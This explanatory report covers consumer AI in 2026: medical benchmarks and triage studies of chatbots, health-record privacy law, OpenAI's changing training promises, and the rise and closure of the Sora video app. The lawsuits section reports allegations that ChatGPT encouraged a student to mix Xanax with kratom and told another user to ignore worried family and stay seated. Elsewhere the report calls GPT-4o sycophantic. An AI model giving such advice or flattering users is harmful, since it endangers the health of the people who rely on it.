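HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, tests models on work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as paperwork, research and advice on a patient's care. At least three physicians write and revise each scoring rubric, according to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*. Onyeije (2026) noted that GPT-5.4 beat the physicians' own answers, with the largest gains in paperwork and research. The highest score by July was 60.5, for GPT-5.6 Sol (LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*). OpenAI chose tasks that its models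 found difficult, so this score doesn't mean that four answers in ten were wrong. OpenAI also reserved GPT-5.6 Sol for subscribers, so the score is little guide to the answers free users got.

OpenAI wrote both tests, and it sells the products that do well on them. If anything, choosing tasks that its own models fail puts OpenAI at a disadvantage against competitors. Outsiders can also run HealthBench themselves, for instance with the version documented in the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*. The bigger problem is that OpenAI decides what the test covers and can train its models to do well on it.

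### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft published a study of diagnosis in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and promoted it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of doctors. The panel asks about the patient's history, orders an examination or a test, and revises its list of possible diagnoses after each result.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and the internet and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

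Most of the diagnostic accuracy comes from the underlying model. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, scored 78.9% on the hard cases. MAI-DxO added about four points and cut the estimated cost of a case from $8,400 to roughly $5,400. On the emergency cases, it made little difference to accuracy or cost. An ordinary assistant may therefore have much of MAI-DxO's diagnostic ability.

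The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases. The emergency cases make a fairer comparison, and the gap there was still 33 percentage points. The simulation also supplied accurate examination findings and the result of any test the system ordered, which is a more serious limitation for someone at home because patients don't arrive with a full set of test results. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, criticised older exam-style tests on similar grounds, saying "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026)). Microsoft next plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal care.

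### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

An assistant under-triages when it treats a case as less urgent than it is. Soon after ChatGPT Health launched, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues measured how often it under-triaged (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. That made 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, or 960 responses.

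Half of the cases had a single correct answer, which three physicians had set using clinical guidelines.

| Correct advice | Responses | ChatGPT Health got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. That figure made headlines, such as Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. But the 64 responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and 28 of the 33 errors were in the asthma scenario. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. Across all six emergencies the rate was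 17%, and it would have been different with another choice of emergencies.

The asthma result is still alarming. ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but recommended waiting a day or two, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Patients can look fairly well at that stage and get worse within hours.

Adding test results raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%. In the mildest cases, it cut unnecessary referrals from 95% to 34%. It didn't help in emergencies, where under-triage was 56% with the results and 47% without, a difference that could be chance. The overall gain seems to support linking medical records, but these test results came from the current illness, while a linked record may contain only last year's.

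A friend's reassurance changed the advice in some borderline cases, though almost always to another acceptable answer. ChatGPT Health showed its crisis-line banner for only 4 of 14 case descriptions involving suicidal thoughts. The researchers found no clear effect of race or sex, but the study recorded too few errors to rule one out.

### Forced answers and later models

Each prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, which isn't how people use it. In conversation it might say "go to hospital tonight if your inhaler doesn't help within the hour", which falls between two of the options. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested whether this format affected the results. Natural questions raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and the models triaged diabetic ketoacidosis correctly every time. In some cases the forced letter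 was a major cause of failure. But the paper rejects the conclusion that natural conversation fixes triage. A 6.4-point difference is also too small to explain 28 errors in 32 asthma responses, unless the effect on that scenario was far larger than average.

A test from November 2026 is more useful on asthma-like cases, because it covers breathing problems and newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports these results for 50 high-risk responses from each model:

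| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triaged | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Severely under-triaged | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Missed at least one warning sign | 6 | 11 | 16 |

ChatGPT's 8% is far better than its record on the asthma attack, but the cases were different, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The 8% comes from only 50 responses, so the true rate could be between about 3% and 19%. OpenAI has also moved users to GPT-6 since then.

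Users can't rely on a model's stated confidence to catch these mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence in its answer. About 96% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots underestimated.

Google tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, by having it take medical histories from 98 real patients at a primary care clinic while physicians watched every chat. The physicians never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Even with no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3%. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician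 relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), goes beyond the evidence because the study had no comparison group. AMIE is also a specialised system, so its results may not apply to Gemini.

### What people do with the advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of ordinary users, with 1,298 British adults. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios, which included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who felt constantly breathless and exhausted (University of Oxford, 2026). They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

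The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average and chose the right action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of cases, which was significantly better, and chose the right action about as often as the people using the models.

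The transcripts show where the knowledge got lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model named one while talking to a user | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| User's final answer included one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from what users left out. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user began with only some of the important facts, and in 9 of those the user never added more. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

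The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. Users then chose which conditions to list, and their choices were correct 39% of the time, barely better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted this. Exam questions on the same conditions didn't predict it, and conversations with simulated patients predicted it only weakly. A high HealthBench score is therefore poor evidence that users will end up with the right answer, although HealthBench, unlike exam questions, gives credit for asking about missing facts.

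The researchers concluded in their summary that people are better off with a web search or their own judgment. The trial supports this for identifying conditions, but not for deciding what to do, where the groups did about equally well. The trial may also exaggerate the problem, because participants worked from a written description, while someone with a real headache can say how it feels and has more reason to answer questions carefully. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and may ask better questions. But the trial suggests that more medical knowledge alone would help little, since the models tested could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time.

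### Clinicians using AI in Kenya

Trials in clinics measure what happens to patients, but they test tools used by clinicians rather than consumers. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported that clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' health. At 16 Kenyan facilities, 103 clinical officers (trained clinicians who are not doctors) treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. About half of the officers had help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had this help and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.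 The trial found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone.

Fewer errors don't always mean healthier patients, because many people recover whatever the clinician does. Failures were so rare that even a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. The trial is better evidence of safety than of benefit, but only for a tool whose suggestions go to a trained person who can see the patient, a check that someone using ChatGPT at home doesn't have.

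### Lawsuits over medical advice

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died in May 2025 after combining alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. They say he was using ChatGPT for guidance on mixing drugs and that it encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by the kratom (Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026). In their complaint, they also say it suggested he could add Benadryl, an antihistamine (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026).

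According to Çıtak (2026), OpenAI replied that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that its handling of distress keeps improving. The point about the version is fair, since Nelson used the sycophantic GPT-4o, which OpenAI has retired. The point about medical care is weaker, because a company that invites people to ask about their health should expect some of them to act on the answers.

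Winters, a Florida man, sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026, the day before it released its redesigned health features. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor, but later stopped doing so, recommended specific drugs and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who wanted him to get help (EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*). It allegedly told him to stay in his recliner until he had "8-10 more" episodes. On 13 July 2025 he nearly died when blood clots reached his lungs, and doctors said that sitting still had probably made this worse. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* calls the case the first of its kind, though the Nelson suit, filed two months earlier, also concerns health advice.

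Winters accuses OpenAI of negligence and of practising medicine without a licence. Both suits also ask the court to halt ChatGPT Health, according to The Next Web and Futurism's *Not a Doctor*. That request is hard to justify, because the product didn't exist until January 2026, after both men had been harmed. The families would need to show that it has the same faults.

No court has yet tested these claims. If they are accurate, ChatGPT's first advice to Winters was right, but its advice got worse over later conversations. The triage tests would miss this kind of failure because they judge a model on a single message. Lawsuits can't show how common such failures are. They also leave out everyone an assistant sent to hospital in time, because those people have no reason to sue.

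### A doctor, a web search or no help

For most serious problems, a doctor is the better choice for anyone who can see one soon, because a doctor can examine the patient, order tests and follow up. The choice is less clear when the appointment is three weeks away, because an assistant answers immediately. Many people ask an assistant to help them decide whether to see a doctor at all, and their alternative is a web search or their own judgment. Bean and colleagues compared assistants with these alternatives. That comparison would be harder to repeat today because Google now puts AI-written answers in its search results.

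Ramaswamy and colleagues compared ChatGPT Health's judgments with those of physicians, but not with those of people deciding alone. Unaided people misjudge urgency too, and the control group in the Oxford trial also tended to underestimate it. Whether an assistant helps therefore depends partly on what its users would have done without it.

Suppose 100 people are having a medical emergency. The assistant tells 85% of them to go to hospital. Of the 100, 80 follow its advice and the other 20 do what they would have done anyway. If only 40% would have gone without its advice, the assistant raises the number who go from 40 to 76. If the symptoms are so obvious that 95% would have gone, it lowers the number from 95 to 87.

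The second result is probably too pessimistic, because ChatGPT Health made no errors on the textbook emergencies. The first may be too optimistic, because its errors were in cases where the danger is harder to see. It told the asthma patient to go to hospital in 4 of 32 responses. If 40 in 100 people would go without its advice, advice at that rate would reduce the number to 18.

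## Health records in the hands of an AI company

Linking a medical record to an assistant may improve its advice, but the main American law on medical privacy doesn't cover the assistant's copy. Suppose the tired user links the hospital record that contains their ferritin result of 9, and ChatGPT explains the result, saves a memory about it and asks another app for recipes. Five organisations may then hold some version of the result.

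### The path of one result

| Step | Who holds the information | Main American rules |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital records the result | The hospital and its software supplier | HIPAA, the medical privacy law |
| A records network fetches it | b.well | Federal breach rule, some state laws |
| ChatGPT syncs a copy | OpenAI | The same, plus OpenAI's promises about synced data |
| ChatGPT mentions the number in a reply | OpenAI, in the chat history | The same laws, but weaker promises |
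| ChatGPT saves a memory about low iron | OpenAI, in the user's memories | The same as for the reply |
| A recipe plugin gets a request for iron-rich dinners | The plugin's company | That company's policy and any of these laws that cover it |

To share medical records with ChatGPT, a user first signs in to their hospital's patient portal from ChatGPT. The user then requests their own records through a company called b.well. ChatGPT has no direct link to MyChart, Epic's patient app, according to Briefly's *OpenAI enters the connected health space with ChatGPT Health*. B.well also supplies Google's health AI work and Perplexity's health product, according to Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected*, so a break-in at b.well could affect users of several assistants.

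OpenAI doesn't create memories directly from synced data. But if the user asks about the ferritin result while memory is on, ChatGPT can create a memory from that conversation and use it in later chats on any topic.

Before a plugin action that could disclose health information, ChatGPT checks that the sharing matches the user's request, and it sometimes asks for confirmation. OpenAI's example is sending a running partner a training plan based on the user's Apple Health data. The check should stop ChatGPT from emailing a lab report to the wrong person. It helps less when the request reveals health information, since a user who asks for iron-rich dinners for heavy periods gives the recipe company most of the information in the lab report.

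Health information in a chat can also come back under HIPAA. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, Benton (2026) interviewed Jordan Dale, Houston Methodist's chief health AI officer, who wants patients to show him their chats. If he adds a chat to a patient's file, HIPAA protects the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's.

### Why HIPAA covers the hospital but not ChatGPT

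Whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health information depends on who holds it. The law covers insurers, most hospitals and doctors, the firms that process their claims, and contractors that handle records for them. These contractors must sign a business associate agreement, which binds them to HIPAA's rules. HIPAA covers Epic because it handles the ferritin result for the hospital, but generally doesn't cover b.well and OpenAI, which handle it for the patient.

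HIPAA also gives patients a right to their records, and a hospital generally can't refuse to send those records to an app merely because it distrusts the app. The rule is sensible because hospitals could otherwise use privacy as an excuse to keep patients from moving elsewhere.

OpenAI told users in *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help page for the January version, that HIPAA does not apply to consumer health products like this one. It does sign business associate agreements for the product it sells to hospitals. Whether HIPAA protects a lab result sent to OpenAI can therefore depend on whether the customer is the hospital or the patient.

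Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has said that sharing records with ChatGPT "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records, which is dangerous", according to Paubox. The copy that OpenAI receives does lose that protection, but the hospital's own copy keeps it.

Under HIPAA, a hospital would generally need a patient's written authorisation before it let an outside company train a general-purpose model on identifiable records, but the law does not require OpenAI to get that authorisation. HIPAA does not guarantee secrecy, though. Hospitals can use records for treatment, billing and their own operations without asking patients, and in 2024 hackers stole data on about 190 million people from Change Healthcare, a claims processor that HIPAA covers.

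### The laws that fill part of the gap

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a Health Breach Notification Rule for companies not covered by HIPAA. It applies to personal health records, meaning electronic records that can draw on several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. Health in ChatGPT fits this description well because it combines hospital records, lab tests and wearable data for its user. After a breach, the company must notify the people affected within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the company must notify the FTC at the same time.

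A breach under this rule includes the company itself sharing data without permission. In 2023 the FTC used the rule against GoodRx, a service for finding cheap medicines, which had passed users' health information to advertising companies including Facebook and Google. GoodRx paid $1.5 million. But the rule wouldn't prevent OpenAI from training on a conversation it already holds.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further. A company needs a person's consent to collect or use their health data beyond what is necessary for the service they asked for. Before it uses the data for a new purpose, it must disclose that purpose and get the person's affirmative consent, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. People can demand that a company delete their data and can sue if it violates the law. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it.

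In its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), OpenAI names both laws and accepts that some of what users provide may be consumer health data under them. Most Americans live in other states, where they depend more on the FTC and on OpenAI's promises.

### Why Europe was left out

OpenAI gave no reason for excluding the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in January. It let in early users from other countries where people couldn't link medical records either, so the lack of a European records network can't be the explanation.

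European data protection law and the medical-device rules are likelier ones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, which for a consumer app would usually be the user's explicit consent. The UK has nearly the same rule, and Swiss law also gives health data special protection.

OpenAI could have asked for consent when users linked an account, but health records also mention relatives who never consented, and facts from a health chat can end up in the assistant's memory. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $1.4 billion on the $35 billion OpenAI expects for 2026. A company could reasonably want to test a product elsewhere first.

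### How OpenAI's promises changed

OpenAI has described its use of health data in three different ways in 2026.

| | January | July | Since 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use linked data | In a separate Health space | In any chat | In any chat |
| Does OpenAI train on the linked data itself? | No | No | No |
| Does it train on conversations that use the data? | No | No, whatever the user's setting | It may, unless the user has turned the setting off |
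| Does it use the linked data to target adverts? | No | No | No |
| Does it use those conversations to target adverts? | No | No | The notice doesn't say |

In July, OpenAI excluded these conversations from training "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT". Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported this promise. The January help page was slightly less firm, because it ruled out training on Health chats in several places but added "by default" in its answer about HIPAA.

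At the start of November, OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* still carried the July promise. But in a notice dated 19 November, OpenAI wrote that conversations referring to linked data, and content derived from that data, "may be used to improve our models depending on your ChatGPT settings". By about 1 December, OpenAI had put the same policy on the help page.

The new policy keeps synced data out of training, but conversations about that data can still be used. If ChatGPT tells a user that their ferritin is 9 and that this is low, OpenAI can train on that reply and on whatever the user says next about their periods, diet and mood. The notice also allows ChatGPT to send an unprompted update when a new record arrives. If OpenAI treats such updates as conversations, a result could become available for training before the user has asked about it.

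OpenAI's stated reason is "To help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant". This is plausible, because real conversations about real records should show where the model misreads a result or misses a warning sign, and simulated patients are a poor substitute. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI abandoned a promise it had made four months earlier, and OpenAI doesn't mention that promise in the notice. It could have got many of the same benefits by asking users to volunteer their conversations.

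OpenAI's choice of an opt-out over an opt-in is some evidence of commercial pressure, because many users would probably refuse if asked directly. That pressure would come from the need for better models rather than from advertisers.

The change also combines with the looser default permissions that OpenAI introduced in September. In July, a new user with default settings saw a request before ChatGPT used their records, and OpenAI didn't train on the conversation, but in December there is no request in an ordinary chat and OpenAI may train on the conversation. Restoring the July terms requires changing two settings in different menus.

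Few users are likely to have noticed the change. OpenAI updated the notice on the day it extended Health to Android phones, its desktop app and its dots. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) mentioned the training policy in one sentence near the end. OpenAI had announced the expansion at the beginning of the month, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026). At that time, the help page still carried the old promise.

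The notice leaves open whether OpenAI can train on conversations that users had before 19 November, when the old promise applied. The FTC warned in 2024 that quietly changing privacy terms to allow AI training on people's data could be unfair or deceptive, especially if the change applied to data already collected. In Washington, a user could also argue that training is a new purpose that requires their affirmative consent. OpenAI could reply that it obtained consent in the app. It could also reply that it removes identifying details before training, and that the Washington law doesn't apply to properly de-identified data.

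The missing promise about advertising may be an oversight. OpenAI still doesn't place adverts in chats about a user's sensitive health conditions, and there is no evidence that it uses conversations about linked records to choose adverts elsewhere. But unlike the July wording, the November wording doesn't rule out that use, and adding one sentence would settle the question.

### Conversations outside the protected space

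The January promise covered only conversations inside ChatGPT's Health space. Among people with access to that space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it, where the user's ordinary training setting applied. Nearly all of ChatGPT's users had no access, so the promise covered none of their health conversations.

Many of the conversations outside the dedicated health space were probably not very sensitive, such as a request for a recipe without nuts, and none of them could draw on linked medical records. But a privacy protection that requires people to switch to that space before they mention their health will miss most of what they say about it.

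The July design was better in this respect because any conversation that used linked data, such as a lab result, was exempt from training wherever it took place. This made the redesign easier to defend, since users lost the separate space but kept the exemption until November.

Users can rebuild part of the January version by creating a project for health conversations with project-only memory. Chats from the old Health space also remain in such a project. This keeps health details out of unrelated chats, but it doesn't override the training setting.

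### Illness inferred from ordinary chats

ChatGPT can learn about a user's health even if they haven't linked anything. A user might ask in March for iron-rich meals, in April whether coffee affects supplements, and in May why they get breathless on the stairs. Anyone who read all three chats would suspect anaemia. With memory on, ChatGPT may have enough information to draw the same conclusion.

The promises about synced data don't cover such a conclusion, because nothing was synced. Even under the July terms, someone who typed in their ferritin result had less protection than someone who linked it. Washington's law is unusual in directly covering health conclusions drawn from other data. Its definition of health data includes information that a company derives from non-health data, for instance with machine learning, and uses to associate a person with a health condition.

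### Anthropic's and Microsoft's terms

When Anthropic introduced links to health records in January, it said it wouldn't use the health data for training and would keep it out of Claude's memory. Microsoft made a similar promise about training when it launched Copilot Health in March. If both companies still follow those launch terms, OpenAI now has the weakest policy of the three on training.

A promise about official record links may not cover every health app that connects to Claude. NiaHealth, a health company whose customers can connect their data to ChatGPT or Claude, warns that OpenAI or Anthropic may use the shared information for training, depending on the customer's account and settings. NiaHealth may just be cautious, but its warning is consistent with Anthropic's general rule, which allows training on consumer chats when the user's setting permits it.

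Neither rival has shown that its policy will last. OpenAI's July promise was at least as explicit as theirs, and it lasted less than four months.

### Court orders, breaches and deletion

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the chats as evidence. For more than four months, OpenAI kept conversations that consumers had deleted, including those about their health.

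The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A judge upheld that order on 5 January 2026, two days before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. In OpenAI's study of mid-2025 use, 5.7% of messages concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. If the same share applies to these older conversations, more than a million of them cover these subjects. Removing names helps, but someone who describes a rare disease, their job and their town may still be recognisable.

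The publishers wanted to know how ChatGPT used their articles and had no interest in anyone's illness, but a divorce lawyer, an insurer or a prosecutor might. Courts can also order hospitals to produce records, but in most states a legal privilege often keeps what patients tell their doctors out of court. SuperAge noted that Sam Altman has acknowledged that conversations with AI have no equivalent protection. SuperAge also said nobody knows how OpenAI would respond if authorities asked for reproductive health data. In its notice, OpenAI reserves the right to disclose data when it believes in good faith that the law requires it.

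None of OpenAI's best-known security failures exposed linked medical records. A bug in March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's chats, and in November 2025 attackers took the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, an outside analytics company. The Mixpanel breach is more relevant here because OpenAI's health notice also allows vendors to handle health data for hosting, customer service and safety monitoring, and each vendor is another place where a breach could happen.

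Deleting everything takes several steps. If the user disconnects the hospital account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. In the January version, disconnecting also deleted the records held by b.well. But the ferritin result stays in any chat that mentioned it until the user deletes that chat, and the user also has to delete any memory about low iron. Deleting the chat alone does not delete the synced record. If OpenAI has already trained a model on the conversation, none of these steps will remove that conversation's influence.

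That last problem is probably small for most people. OpenAI says it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats, and a model is unlikely to repeat one person's blood test to a stranger. A bigger concern for many may be that OpenAI's staff or contractors can review some of the content used to improve its models.

### The case for linking records

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, argued for linking records with a story of her own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). She was in hospital with a kidney stone and an infection, and a junior doctor prescribed a standard antibiotic. ChatGPT, which had her medical history, flagged that the drug could reactivate a dangerous infection from years before. The doctor was relieved that Simo spoke up, and said she had only a few minutes per patient and that the records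 were badly organised.

This is one story, which an executive told at the product's launch. But the problem is common, and patients with several doctors may be the only people who see all their records. Dale makes a related point from the hospital's side, that AI answers go wrong when patients leave out context. A linked record can supply facts that a patient forgets or doesn't know are important.

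The safeguards protect against some risks much better than others. OpenAI encrypts all chats and adds further encryption for linked data. This protects against someone who steals a disk or intercepts the connection, but OpenAI must be able to read the data to answer questions, so a court can order it to hand the data over. Users can set ChatGPT to request permission each time before it uses their records. Parents can turn Health off for a teenager's linked account, which also deletes the synced data but leaves existing chats.

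For many people, the realistic alternative to linking health records is uploading them. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* cites an April survey by Tebra, a medical software company, in which only 34% of those who used ChatGPT for health had never uploaded health information, and 17% had uploaded blood test results. The special promises that cover synced data don't apply to uploaded files, so linking may be the safer way to share a whole record.

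Most questions don't need a whole health record. Linking hospital records to an assistant can bring in everything the hospital has, including an old psychiatric diagnosis or a pregnancy that the user would rather not share. Someone who only wants to understand a ferritin result can turn off model training, type in that one number, and get much the same explanation.

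## Social apps built on AI-generated video and images

Since 2025 AI companies have also built features meant for an audience. The most ambitious were synthetic feeds, which are scrolling social feeds made up mostly of AI-generated images or video. OpenAI's Sora and Meta's Vibes are the best-known examples. Instagram's main feed isn't a synthetic feed, even though it contains many AI-generated pictures, because people post them among personal photographs. A shared chat exposes something more personal than either kind of feed, because the user may have written it with no audience in mind.

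AI-generated feeds appeal to companies because they depend less on users' willingness to make content. An ordinary social network needs millions of people to keep posting, but most would rather watch. With a built-in video generator, anyone can post by typing a sentence, and the company could eventually make the videos itself. OpenAI acknowledged a danger of such feeds when it launched Sora, listing "RL-sloptimized feeds" among people's concerns. RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model to get higher scores and helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. If the score were viewing time, a video generator would learn to make the videos people find hardest to stop watching.

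### The Sora app

OpenAI opened its free Sora app on 30 September 2025 to invited iPhone users in the United States and Canada. A user described a scene, and a model called Sora 2 produced a short video with speech and sound effects. Other people could watch or remix the video.

Sora's main new feature was the character, which OpenAI also called a cameo. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here*, a user recorded one short video with audio in the app to verify their identity and capture their face and voice. Sora could then put them into any scene. Users decided who else could use their character and could withdraw that permission. They could also see and remove any video they appeared in, including other people's unpublished drafts.

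Sora's permission system was a serious attempt at consent, and much stricter than the rules on ordinary social networks, where a friend can post an embarrassing photo without asking. But users approved who could use their character, not each scene it appeared in. Someone who gave a classmate permission might later find a video of themselves drunk at a wedding that never took place. They could delete the video from Sora, but not from the phones of people who had already saved it.

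OpenAI also published rules for the feed. By default, the feed favoured videos from people the user followed or interacted with, and videos likely to inspire the user to make their own. Users could tell the ranking system in plain language what they wanted to see. Teenagers had a default limit on how many videos they saw each day, and parents could switch off personalisation. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the information the ranking system could use, including likes, remixes, the user's city and, unless the user turned this off, their ChatGPT history. A person who had asked ChatGPT about divorce could therefore have been shown videos about it, possibly while their spouse was watching.

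OpenAI promised that it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the Sora app for creation instead of consumption. The Sora team later said that nearly everyone made a video on their first day and that 70% made one when they returned, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. Those figures are a good sign that the design worked as intended, but they don't show how many people returned. The figure would be 70% even if only 10 of every 100 users came back and 7 of them made a video.

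In the launch announcement, OpenAI also stated the critics' third premise surprisingly directly. It attributed many of the problems with other apps to business models that reward decisions "at odds with user wellbeing". It said its only plan for making money from Sora was to let people pay for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) instead described the app as an attempt to win the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract on TikTok and Instagram. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can launch a free product with no advertising plan and still know that a large audience is valuable.

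### Dead celebrities, copyright and Disney

Sora's consent system protected living people, who could choose whether to record themselves, but not the dead. Users soon made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. AP reported that OpenAI restricted such videos only after family estates and an actors' union protested. By February 2026, OpenAI's rules barred the feed from showing videos of living people who hadn't consented, or of dead public figures in contexts where their likeness wasn't permitted.

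OpenAI handled copyright the same way. The app at first let users freely use well-known films, cartoons and actors' likenesses, but OpenAI had to retreat within days, according to The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*. Studios and performers later got more control. In both disputes, OpenAI released the permissive version and left the people affected to object. Famous estates and Hollywood studios got results quickly because they have lawyers and press attention, but the family of someone who wasn't famous would have had a harder time.

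The dispute with Hollywood led to a deal in December 2025, when Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters, including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella, for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, instead of a cash licensing fee. Disney was therefore betting on OpenAI's future value. It also hoped to bring the technology to its streaming service, Disney+.

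OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, Disney withdrew, and no money changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. The app stopped working on 26 April, less than seven months after its launch.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Sora initially topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. But new downloads fell 32% from November to December 2025, a month when most apps do well, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios cites a fall of 45% by January. If that is measured from December, January's downloads were about 37% of November's.

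Downloads count new users, so they are indirect evidence of whether people kept using the app. They would also decline if everyone interested had already installed it. But Appfigures also found that users' spending was falling from month to month, which fits much better with people losing interest.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave a different reason. "We just are facing a lack of compute," she told CNBC, adding that OpenAI often holds back models and features for the same reason. Video takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI's healthiest design choice, encouraging users to create rather than scroll, increased the amount needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one video costs 50 cents to generate. If a million people each make two a day, OpenAI spends $1 million a day. If one person in a hundred makes two and the rest only watch, it spends $10,000, plus a small amount to deliver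 the videos. In this example, a feed that encourages creation is about a hundred times as expensive as one that encourages scrolling, and it also leaves users less time to look at any adverts.

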